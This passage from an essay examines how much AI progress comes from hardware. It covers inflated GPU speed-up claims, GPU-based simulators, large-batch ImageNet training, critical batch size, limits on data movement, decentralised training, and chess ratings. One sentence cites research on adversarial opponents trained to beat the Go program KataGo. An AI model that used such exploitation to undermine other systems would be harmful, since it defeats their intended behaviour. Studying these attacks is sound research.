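| 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

Most of the jump in speed-up between the second and third rows came from the CPU program slowing down. The layer becomes 8.8 times larger and the GPU takes 7.5 times as long, but the CPU takes 31 times as long. If the CPU's time had grown in proportion to the layer, the speed-up would have been 19 instead of 68. Raina and colleagues attribute the higher speed-ups for large layers to the GPU's greater efficiency with large matrices, but this explains only a small part of the increase.

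The gains were also smaller for other models. A network that divides an image into overlapping patches, and therefore multiplies many small matrices, ran about 10 times faster on the GPU. Sparse coding, another method for learning from unlabelled data, ran 5 to 15 times faster.

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same type of card to train networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The main training calculations ran 40 times faster than on the CPU. The program also distorted the training images slightly before each pass to add variety, and this part ran only 10 times faster because they ported just its slowest step to the GPU. Their best network trained for 114.5 hours and misclassified 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method. Training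 it at the speed of their CPU program would have taken about six months.

The learning algorithm was decades old, and the network had a simpler design than its competitors. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress may matter more than progress in algorithms and software. But a 40-fold speed-up supports that conclusion only if it came mostly from the hardware.

### How a weak baseline inflates a speed-up

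By 2010, researchers in many fields were reporting that GPUs ran their programs 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. Lee and colleagues, who all worked at Intel, tested this on 14 types of computation, with programs tuned for each chip. The GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times faster than the Core i7. This is a geometric mean, and a simple average of the speed-ups would be 3.6. For several of these computations, they contrasted their results with earlier claims:

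| Computation | Earlier claim | With both sides tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow (lattice Boltzmann method) | 114 | 5.0 |
| Pricing financial options by random sampling | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying a mostly empty matrix by a vector | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Counting pixels by brightness (histogram) | 40 | 1.7 |

The CPU was faster at two of the 14 tasks, sorting and a calculation from game physics. The GPU's largest speed-up was 15-fold, in detecting collisions between objects, where it used circuits meant for drawing surface textures.

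The earlier claims differ so much from these results partly because some studies compared a powerful GPU with a weak CPU, such as a laptop chip. More often, studies compared a carefully tuned GPU program with an untuned CPU program. The Core i7 has four cores, and each can process four numbers with one instruction, so a simple program that uses one core and handles one number at a time gets only a sixteenth of the chip's arithmetic rate. Reading memory in an inconvenient order makes it slower still. Lee and colleagues made sorting and searching 3 to 5 times faster just by working on blocks of data small enough to fit in the cache.

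A reported speed-up is thus the product of two factors:

reported speed-up = (tuned CPU time / GPU time) × (untuned CPU time / tuned CPU time)

In the fluid-flow example, the 114-fold speedup is about a 5-fold gain from the GPU multiplied by a 23-fold gain that better programming could have achieved without a GPU.

Intel sells CPUs, so its researchers had an interest in this result. They compared Intel's latest processor with a graphics card that Raina and colleagues had used the year before. But they left out the time for copying data to the card, which favours the GPU. In lecture slides for a university course, Black-Schaffer called the study "quite honest from all appearances". The same slides show that the choice of GPU matters. AMD's Radeon 5870 from 2009 had a peak rate of 2,720 billion FLOP per second, nearly three times the GTX 280's, and delivered about 18 times as much peak arithmetic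 per watt as an Intel CPU. Intel was not alone in its doubts. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, discussed the study together with a Georgia Tech paper, "On the Limits of GPU Acceleration".

Lee and colleagues tested matrix multiplication, though not neural network training. The GPU reached 364 billion FLOP per second and the CPU 94 billion, a ratio of 3.9. These figures help estimate how much of Raina and colleagues' speed-up came from the GPU. Raina and colleagues' algorithm needs five matrix multiplications per training step, or about 10 operations per weight and example. For the layer with 36.9 million weights, the GPU therefore performed about 270 billion FLOP per second, which is respectable, but the two CPU cores performed only about 4 billion. Two cores of the Core i7 that Lee and colleagues tested should reach about 47 billion. Against a CPU program that efficient, the GPU speed-up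 would have been about 6 instead of 68.

The CPU baseline seems reasonably careful, since Raina and colleagues tried two highly optimised mathematics libraries and reported the faster one. Large speed-ups can apparently arise even when researchers put reasonable effort into both the CPU and GPU programs, because one of the programs may run into a problem that nobody has investigated.

Cireşan and colleagues do not say how much they optimized their CPU program. They adjusted the weights after every image, so the program used each weight only briefly before fetching the next, and the speed depended mainly on memory bandwidth. One of their main GPU routines read memory at 115 gigabytes per second. The Core i7's peak is 32 gigabytes per second, so a well-optimized program on that chip might run such a routine only about 4 times slower than the GPU. Their own CPU was older, but this probably does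 not explain a 40-fold difference.

The ports were still very useful. Researchers who had only a slow CPU program got their results in days instead of months, and the new program ran 40 or 70 times faster. But attributing all of that speedup to the GPU is a mistake that can badly distort a forecast. At Epoch AI's current rate, a factor of 68 equals about 10 years of hardware progress, while a factor of 6 equals only about 4.

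### Three machines instead of a thousand

The clearest example of a large gain within one year is a pair of networks that learned to recognise faces from unlabelled images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network on 10 million stills from YouTube videos, then searched it for the single neuron whose output best separated faces from other images. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with GPUs in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*.

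| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs (Nvidia GTX 680) |
| Training time | 3 days | "a couple of days" |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Copies of the network during training | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the best neuron for faces | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy of the best neuron for human bodies | 77% | 80% |
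| Accuracy of the best neuron for cats | 75% | 73% |

Answering "no face" every time would have given about 65% accuracy. The number of machines fell by a factor of 333 while the training time hardly changed, so the gain was mostly in cost. This allowed researchers without access to a thousand machines to run such experiments.

The two runs are similar enough for a rough comparison. They used the same kind of images at the same size, nearly the same network design, and similar tests. But Coates and colleagues also changed the method. They trained the layers one after another instead of all together, and they used the same weights to encode and reconstruct an image, which saves memory, whereas Le and colleagues used separate ones. Le and colleagues report how long they trained but not how many times the network went through the images, so nobody can tell from the papers whether the two networks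 did the same amount of learning.

GPUs alone cannot explain the factor of 333. If each of the 16,000 cores was as fast as a core of the Core i7, together they could have multiplied matrices at about 380 trillion FLOP per second. The 12 GPUs could do about 10 trillion. So the CPU cluster probably had far more computing power than the three GPU machines but used very little of it for productive work.

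Some of the reasons are known. According to an appendix to the preprint of Le and colleagues' paper (2011), only some of each machine's cores did arithmetic, while others read data or sent it over the network. Each copy of the neural network ran across 169 machines, which had to exchange results constantly. The five copies also updated a shared set of weights without waiting for each other, so some updates were computed from outdated weights.

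With only 12 GPUs there was much less to coordinate, but ordinary networking would still have been too slow. Coates and colleagues calculated that even if a network fits on one GPU, copying its weights to another machine over Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds, while the GPU needs only milliseconds per image to compute how to adjust them. They therefore split the network itself across the GPUs, which reduced the amount of data the GPUs had to exchange, and connected the machines with InfiniBand, which is much faster than Ethernet.

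Their first GPU program reached 300 billion FLOP per second on a card capable of more than 1 trillion, because each neuron looked at only a small patch of the image, which left most of the weight matrix empty. They changed the network so that neurons came in groups looking at exactly the same patch. The program could then treat each group as a small, full matrix, and its most important steps ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP per second.

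The extra speed did not automatically produce better networks. Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11 billion weights, which took about three days on 16 machines. Its best neuron for faces reached 86.5%, slightly worse than the smaller network's, and it also did worse on bodies and cats. They suspected that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### Moving the simulated world onto the GPU

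About ten years later, a similar change happened in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. For example, a simulated robot tries a movement, a simulator computes the result, and the learning algorithm adjusts the neural network that controls the robot. Traditionally, the network ran on a GPU and the simulator on CPUs, so data had to move between them at every step.

In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) ran both the simulator and the learning algorithm on the GPU, so the algorithm could read the simulator's results directly from memory. They reported that this made training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a CPU simulator. At the lower end, a ten-hour training run would take six minutes. PureJaxRL, a library of training programs, applied the same idea to simpler tasks by combining the simulated environment and the learning algorithm in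 one GPU program.

The gain is almost entirely in throughput. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a comparison of seven GPU simulation frameworks, defines a simulator's speed as

FPS = (number of environments × steps per environment) / time

where FPS stands for frames per second and an environment is one copy of the simulated scene. A simulator can reach a very high FPS by running thousands of slow copies. Isaac Gym simulated 16,384 robot hands at once and computed 150,000 steps a second on one A100, but each hand advanced by only about nine steps a second.

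A GPU is slower than a CPU when it runs only one copy of a simulation. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) found that the CPU was the fastest option for a single simulated humanoid environment, because the GPU spent most of its time waiting. GPU simulators therefore help only if the learning algorithm can make good use of many attempts at the same time.

A GPU's measured speedup depends heavily on how many CPU processes it is compared with. In the same measurements, one CPU process computed 1,957 steps a second on one task, and eight processes computed 14,263. A GPU 100 times faster than one process would therefore be only about 14 times faster than eight. Makoviychuk and colleagues work at Nvidia, which makes GPUs, so it is worth checking how many CPU cores any such comparison used.

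Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, processes over 900,000 frames a second on eight GPUs while training a robot hand to grasp and lift objects, and over 1.6 million while training an arm to open a drawer (*Isaac Lab*, 2025). Throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. But some of the work still runs on the CPU. A workstation with one GPU and a very fast CPU nearly matched a server with two GPUs, which the developers attribute mainly to the remaining CPU bottlenecks.

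Dividing 900,000 by eight gives 112,500 frames per GPU, which cannot be meaningfully compared with Isaac Gym's 150,000. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, points out that the newer figure includes the time for learning and the older one does not. The tasks and GPUs also differ. Of 47 papers in the survey that used such a simulator, 19 did not mention how many environments they ran, so readers cannot tell how much their training relied on parallel copies.

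### The dispute over Genesis

The most striking speed claim was about Genesis, a simulator released in December 2024. An article in The Decoder, *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality*, reported that the simulator could run simple scenes at up to 43 million frames per second.

Genesis reached this number by simulating 30,000 robot arms at once on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, so each arm got about 1,430 frames a second. Since 43 million frames a second equals 430,000 times real time, one simulated second consists of 100 frames. Each arm therefore ran only about 14 times faster than real time, and the rest of the speedup came from running 30,000 arms in parallel.

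Stone Tao, a developer of the competing simulator ManiSkill, criticised the claim in a blog post. In an online discussion, he said he thought the developers had probably run the same scene in every simulator, rather than a simpler one in Genesis. But he considered the scene a poor test of real use, because the arm touched nothing and the simulation used low accuracy. A robot that learns to walk or handle objects constantly touches things, and Tao expected the speed to drop significantly once the simulator had to calculate the contact forces.

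Tao's criticism seems right, and it differs from the weak-baseline problem. Tuning every simulator equally well does not help if the test leaves out the part of the task that takes the most compute. Genesis's developers seem to have moved away from the claim, since *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the project's main description no longer gives any throughput figure. Genesis AI's *The role of simulation in scalable robotics* instead emphasises that testing a robot's control program in simulation has become about 100 times faster, a much more modest claim that concerns evaluation, not training.

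### Why a port is largely a one-off gain

Porting a program to a GPU can speed it up by moving it to a faster chip and by making better use of the hardware, but later improvements have much less to add. The matrix routines that Coates and colleagues rewrote ran at 65% to 82% of the speed of a standard matrix multiplication on the same card, so even perfect tuning could have made them only 1.2 to 1.5 times faster.

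The handwriting networks show the same pattern. In 2010, the GPU program updated 5 billion weights a second and was 40 times faster than the CPU. The follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reports 7.5 billion updates a second and a speedup of "more than 50 times" over the CPU. The 1.5-fold increase in the update rate in a year is substantial, but far smaller than extrapolating from the port would have suggested.

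After a program is ported to GPUs, its speed depends mostly on how quickly GPUs improve, on further tuning (which AI systems now do in part), and on how many GPUs it uses. Neural networks benefited from later improvements in GPUs, which they would have missed if they had stayed on CPUs. The GTX 280 in Lee and colleagues' tests multiplied matrices at 364 billion FLOP per second, and the GTX 680 that Coates and colleagues used a few years later reached 1,080 billion.

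Other parts of an AI system can still move to GPUs later, as simulators did more than a decade after neural networks first did. A forecast should allow for occasional jumps in speed when researchers port another slow component, but it should not treat one jump as an annual rate of progress. Amdahl's law also limits the next jump. If the part still on the CPU takes 20% of the running time, even an infinitely fast port would make the whole system only 1.25 times faster.

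## Spreading one training run over many machines

Training a neural network takes many steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Extra GPUs can shorten training by making each step faster or by reducing the number of steps.

In a step, the program takes a batch of training examples and computes the gradient, which describes how the network's error on those examples would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

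new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The programmer chooses the learning rate. If it is too low, training takes too many steps, and if it is too high, the weights overshoot and training fails.

### Ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the network and computes the gradient for its own share of each batch of examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which gives each GPU the same total, so they all make the same update.

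*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each of N GPUs must receive at least 2(N − 1)/N numbers per weight in every step. This minimum is 1.75 with 8 GPUs and almost exactly 2 with 2,048, so the traffic per GPU hardly grows as GPUs are added.

Ordinary networking can be fast enough to spread one training run over many machines. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, calculated the bandwidth needed to train ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. Its gradient takes up 100 megabytes, so each server has to exchange about 200 megabytes per step. A GPU of the time needed 120 milliseconds to compute the gradient, and most of the exchange can happen during that time, because the gradient for one layer is ready while the GPU is still working on the next. This requires about 15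 gigabits a second including overheads, and their network cards could handle 50.

The order in which the servers exchange data also affects how long the exchange takes. Passing data around a ring takes 32 servers 62 rounds of messages, while exchanging it in pairs, with a different partner each time, takes 10. Goyal and colleagues found that exchanging in pairs was three times faster.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices, so each GPU multiplies the same examples by a different part of a matrix. The GPUs must combine their partial results within every layer before continuing, which requires very fast links. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a different set of layers and passes its results to the next GPU. This moves much less data, but each example still has to go through all the layers in order. To keep the later GPUs from sitting idle, the program cuts the batch into small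 pieces that follow each other through the layers.

Some models contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token to only one of them. Putting these experts on different GPUs is called expert parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are no other basic options, because a single matrix multiplication can only be divided along the batch or along the dimensions of the weight matrix, and anything else means giving different multiplications to different GPUs.

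### The ImageNet race

Between 2017 and 2019, several companies competed to train ResNet-50 as fast as possible on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Training usually goes through all the photographs 90 times, which took 29 hours on eight GPUs. Goyal and colleagues at Facebook did it in an hour in June 2017. Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda needed 15 minutes in November 2017 (*Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*). Jia, Song and colleagues reported 6.6 minutes in July 2018 (*Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision*), and Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues reported 74.7 seconds in March 2019 (*Yet Another Accelerated SGD*).

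| Date | GPUs | Batch size | Time | Accuracy | GPU-hours | Speed-up per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 P100 | 256 | 29 hours | 75.3% | 232 | 1 |
| June 2017 | 256 P100 | 8,192 | 1 hour | 76.3% | 256 | 0.91 |
| November 2017 | 1,024 P100 | 32,768 | 15 minutes | 74.9% | 255 | 0.91 |
| July 2018 | 2,048 P40 | 65,536 | 6.6 minutes | 75.8% | 225 | 1.03 |
| March 2019 | 2,048 V100 | 81,920 | 74.7 seconds | 75.1% | 42 | 5.5 |

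The last column is the speedup over the baseline divided by the increase in the number of GPUs. A value of 1 means that training sped up in proportion to the number of GPUs.

The two 2017 runs used the same type of GPU as the baseline. Training was 29 times faster with 32 times as many GPUs, and 116 times faster with 128 times as many. The number of GPU-hours rose slightly, so training finished much sooner but was no cheaper.

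The value of 0.91 for November 2017 is somewhat high because the baseline ran on different and apparently slower software. Akiba and colleagues report that their 1,024 GPUs ran at 80% of the efficiency of a single eight-GPU machine, so their own program would have needed about 25.5 hours on eight GPUs.

Faster chips and better software account for the jump in the last row. Yamazaki and colleagues used as many GPUs as Jia and colleagues, but newer ones, and were 5.3 times faster. They also list a 2018 Sony run that took 2 minutes on 3,456 V100s, or 115 GPU-hours. Sony's run used half the GPU-hours of the P40 run, and the 2019 run cut them by another factor of 2.7 with the same chip as Sony's. This split is rough, since the teams' programs differed throughout and 2,048 GPUs are easier to keep busy than 3,456, but it suggests that software contributed at least as much as the new chip.

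Data parallelism sped up training by reducing the number of steps rather than by making each step faster. With batches of 256, going through ImageNet 90 times took 450,000 steps of about 0.23 seconds each. In June 2017, a run took only about 14,000 steps of about 0.26 seconds each. By March 2019, the number of steps had fallen to 1,440. Compared with the run using batches of 256, that was a reduction by a factor of 312, while the time per step had fallen by a factor of only 4.5. So most of the 1,400-fold gain in speed depended on the network learning as much from 1,440 large steps as it had from 450,000 small ones.

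The fastest run was almost as accurate as the June 2017 run, scoring 1.2 percentage points lower on test images. Yamazaki and colleagues followed the rules of MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests, which required 74.9% accuracy. They report that training with larger batches fell below this. The 74.7 seconds also exclude the many trials they ran to choose their learning-rate schedule. Someone training a new kind of network would have to run such trials first.

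More machines could not have made that run very much faster either. According to its log, about 6 of the 74.7 seconds passed before the first training step. By Amdahl's law, this start-up time alone would limit any further speed-up to a factor of 12.

### Keeping the accuracy with large batches

A run with batches 32 times larger takes 1/32 as many steps through the same data, so each step has to achieve more. Goyal and colleagues therefore multiplied the learning rate by k when they made the batch k times larger. The reasoning is that k small steps add up to about the same movement as one step k times longer, provided the gradient hardly changes along the way.

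The gradient does change quickly at the beginning of training, when the weights are still random. Goyal and colleagues therefore began with the learning rate for small batches and raised it gradually to the full value over the first five passes through the data. This is called warm-up. They tested it, and several alternatives, with batches of 8,192:

| Method | Error on test images |
|---|---|
| Batches of 256 (baseline) | 23.6% |
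| Learning rate unchanged | 41.7% |
| Learning rate 32 times higher, no warm-up | 24.8% |
| Low rate for five passes, then a jump to the full rate | 25.9% |
| Gradual warm-up to the full rate | 23.7% |

The rule stopped working well beyond this batch size. With batches of 16,384 the error rose to 24.8%, and beyond 65,536 training failed completely.

Akiba and colleagues reached a batch size of 32,768 by further changing the start of training. They began with RMSprop, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to how large its recent gradients were. They then switched gradually to the standard method, because a sudden switch made the results much worse.

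*Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) gives a more general reason why high learning rates fail. It reports the ratio of the size of each layer's weights to the size of its gradient in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. After one training step, the ratio was about 6 in the first layer and 1,345 in a later one. A learning rate that suits the later layer would change the first layer's weights by far more than their own size, while one that suits the first layer would barely change the later one.

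Their method, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), gives each layer its own learning rate:

rate for the layer = trust coefficient × (size of the layer's weights / size of its gradient)

The trust coefficient is small, 0.001 in their AlexNet experiments. Each layer now changes by a similar fraction of its own size in every step, however large its gradient is. With LARS and warm-up, ResNet-50 lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy when the batch grew from 256 to 32,768. For batches of 65,536, Jia and colleagues report 76.2% accuracy with LARS and 73.2% without it. According to the review *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), LARS influenced later methods for training large language models, especially LAMB.

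These changes required almost no extra computation, but without them most of the additional GPUs would have been useless. The teams also had to speed up the exchange of gradients. Jia and colleagues combined many small messages into fewer large ones and collected the gradients within groups of 16 GPUs before exchanging them between groups. With 1,024 GPUs, the grouping reduces the number of communication rounds from 2,046 to 186. They say that ResNet-50 trained up to 11 times faster with their communication software than with a standard Nvidia library on the same cluster.

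A weak baseline probably accounts for much of that figure. Akiba and colleagues had used the same library on 1,024 GPUs and kept 70% of the efficiency of a single GPU, so even perfect communication would have made their run only 1.4 times faster. The library's standard method seems to have been particularly ill-suited to the cluster that Jia and colleagues used.

### The critical batch size

Batch size still had a limit with LARS. Yang You and colleagues also trained a modified AlexNet with batches of 32,768. After the usual 100 passes through the data, it reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for batches of 512. After 200 passes, it reached 59.9%. The larger batches needed twice as many passes to come close to the same accuracy, but took 32 times fewer steps.

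McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain this trade-off by the noise in the gradient. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all possible examples. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch improves it enough to make nearly twice as much progress per step. When the batch is very large, the estimate is already almost exact, so doubling it doubles the work for almost the same step. The change happens near a batch size called the noise scale, which in its simplest form is

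B_noise = (sum of the variances of the gradient's components) / (squared length of the true gradient)

where the variances describe how much the gradient differs from one example to the next.

Let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples that a run needs to reach a certain performance, and let S_min and E_min be the lowest possible values of each. In most of their experiments, McCandlish and colleagues found that

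(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

They define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min. With a fixed batch size B, a run of S steps uses E = B × S examples. To solve for S, write x for S/S_min − 1. Then E/E_min = 1 + 1/x = (1 + x)/x, and E = B × S becomes E_min × (1 + x)/x = B × S_min × (1 + x). The factor 1 + x cancels, leaving x = B_crit/B, and therefore

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

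| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_crit | 11 | 1.1 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 | 101 |

Far below the critical batch size, adding GPUs raises the total cost of training very little, because ten times as many GPUs finish nearly ten times sooner. Going from B_crit to 10 × B_crit also takes ten times as many GPUs, but the number of steps only falls from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, S_min, so training becomes 1.8 times faster and costs 5.5 times as much. Beyond that, more data parallelism gives practically no speedup, since at least S_min steps have to happen one after another.

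For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size of about 15,000. By the formula, batches of 81,920 should need more than six times as many images as batches of 256, yet Yamazaki and colleagues used the same 90 passes and lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy against the baseline. The standard 90 passes may have been more than small batches needed. But McCandlish and colleagues also note that they did not use LARS, unlike the studies that trained with larger batches. The critical batch size probably depends on the training method as well as the task, so better algorithms can raise it.

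The critical batch size also varies between tasks. In one set of experiments, it ranged from 20, for a small network that compresses images of house numbers, to at least 10 million, for a system learning the video game Dota 2. It tends to be larger for harder tasks, and it often grows tenfold or more during training, because the gradient shrinks as the network improves while the differences between examples remain. Model size seems to matter little in itself, although larger models reach a lower error and therefore end up with a higher critical batch size. The noise scale predicts the critical batch size only to within about an order of magnitude, so developers still have to test which batch size works best.

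This pattern helps developers of large language models, who want to use far more GPUs than anyone used for ImageNet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which still meant about 235,000 sequential steps.

### Data movement and latency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run can become before its GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model of a three-month run.

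Each GPU's share of a matrix multiplication can be modelled as a block with three sides, two from the weight matrix and one from the batch. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, and the data the GPU has to move is proportional to its surface area. If eight times as many GPUs work on the same multiplication, each side of the block halves. Each GPU then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per operation. At some point the links between GPUs can't carry data fast enough, and utilisation falls.

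With 2024 technology, they estimate that this starts at about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest training run at the time. The fastest specialised links between servers could raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. At about 10^31 FLOP, latency makes a three-month run impossible, however many GPUs the developer buys. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same work, gives slightly higher values of 2 × 10^28 for the first threshold and 2 × 10^31 for the latency limit.

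The latency limit exists because a run has to process its batches one after another and, within each batch, its layers one after another. A three-month run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, which would leave 33 seconds for each of DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 steps. In one calculation, Epoch AI assumes that the usable batch size grows with the dataset size to the power of 0.3. A run with 1,000 times as much data would then need about 126 times as many steps, each finishing within about a quarter of a second. In that time, the data has to pass forwards and backwards through every layer, with the GPUs exchanging results along the way. Such a run would take about a million times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, because developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset.

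Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the first threshold in about three years and the latency limit in about seven, assuming growth of 4.2 times a year. This still looks about right. According to Epoch AI's figures from December 2025, the largest runs used at most about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and this was growing by a factor of 5 a year. At that rate, they would reach 10^28 FLOP in late 2027 at the earliest.

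I would not treat these thresholds as fixed, and neither do Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

They name two ways to raise these limits: larger batches, and models with fewer but wider layers. Either would turn some of the sequential work into parallel work, though they warn that both may be hard to achieve. Better links alone would allow runs at most about 100 times larger. The ImageNet race is a reason for some optimism, since the largest workable batch grew tenfold in less than two years, mostly through better algorithms. But their model leaves out some of the data that real language models have to move, so actual runs should hit the limits somewhat earlier than it predicts.

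### Training over slow connections

All these runs used fast links within one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large cloud companies could instead spread a run over several data centres, and how volunteers or small companies could train a model together over the internet.

Cloud companies might spread a training run over several sites because, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out, it is hard to find five gigawatts of power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

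Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging a single update of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would take about 8 days, and exchanging all 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each participant, or node, holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a number of inner steps without contacting the others. The nodes then combine their weight changes since the last exchange into one outer step and continue from the same new weights. With 500 inner steps, the nodes exchange 500 times less data, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of performance. For DeepSeek-V3, this would cut the 5,000 years to about 10 years. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 would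 further reduce the time to about 16 months.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes more compute as the number of nodes grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one node to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If this trend continued, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one to get the same result, although nobody has tested this.

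DiLoCo also requires every node to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Pluralis Research, a decentralised training company, instead uses pipeline parallelism, so each node holds only a few layers. This becomes easier as models grow, because doubling the layers' width doubles the data passed between them but quadruples the arithmetic. Pluralis also compresses this data by up to 100 times and has trained a model with 8 billion weights.

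As of December 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest centralised ones. One of them, INTELLECT-1 from the company Prime Intellect, had 10 billion weights. Its nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so communication took up only 16% of the time.

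Epoch AI thinks runs at the scale of the largest centralised ones are technically feasible over the internet. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model 8 times larger than INTELLECT-1, and that exchanging data during training instead of afterwards would double the size again. Since compute grows with the square of model size, a model 16 times larger would need 256 times the compute, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still well below the largest centralised runs, so the claim depends on combining these methods with others, such as more inner steps. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of these techniques are untested at scale or in combination.

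Finding enough computers may be harder. Internet-based training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that they could still grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. The lower end is based on Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, and the upper end on Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin's chips cannot train neural networks, so that comparison only shows how much money a decentralised network can attract.

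At the current growth rate of 20-fold a year, internet-based runs would grow by the remaining factor of 50 to 5,000 in 1.3 to 2.8 years, not the three to six years that Epoch AI gives. If centralised runs kept growing 5-fold a year, they would become almost 100 times larger in 2.8 years, and internet-based runs would still be about 20 times smaller. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that internet-based runs are unlikely to catch up this decade.

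### Jobs that need little communication

Slow links matter much less if the computers can work independently. In reinforcement learning, computers can generate a language model's attempts at problems without contacting each other, and the version of the model they use can be a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

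Folding@home needs even less communication because each volunteer's computer works on its own part of the problem. The project simulates how proteins move, which is useful for finding drugs. When many new volunteers joined during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, its throughput peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. But in any one simulation, the positions of the atoms at each moment depend on their positions just before. Ten times as many volunteers can therefore finish ten times as many simulations in a month, but each simulation takes just as long.

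## Chess and Go: what a better program is worth in hardware

Researchers can test how much hardware a better chess program replaces by playing a 1990s program on a modern computer against a modern program slowed to the speed it would have had on a 1990s machine. Wins and losses also measure quality more clearly than the results of most AI tasks do.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A is rated d points above player B, A's expected score per game is

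E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. Human chess ratings range from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest on record, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

Only differences between ratings matter, so two rating lists can give the same program different numbers. The gap between two programs also varies from list to list. Version 13 of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, was 631 points ahead of version 3 in the developers' tests between Stockfish versions, but 379 points ahead on a list that includes many other programs.

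A high rating also does not guarantee good results against every opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by opponents trained to exploit it.

### A world champion on a 1990s desktop computer

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) examines how much hardware a modern program would have needed to do the same.

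Chess programs try possible moves and replies and evaluate the resulting positions, so a slower computer examines fewer positions in the same time. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, and had it play thousands of games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, when slowed to the equivalent of 68 million instructions per second. A 1994 Intel 486 processor could execute about 70 million.

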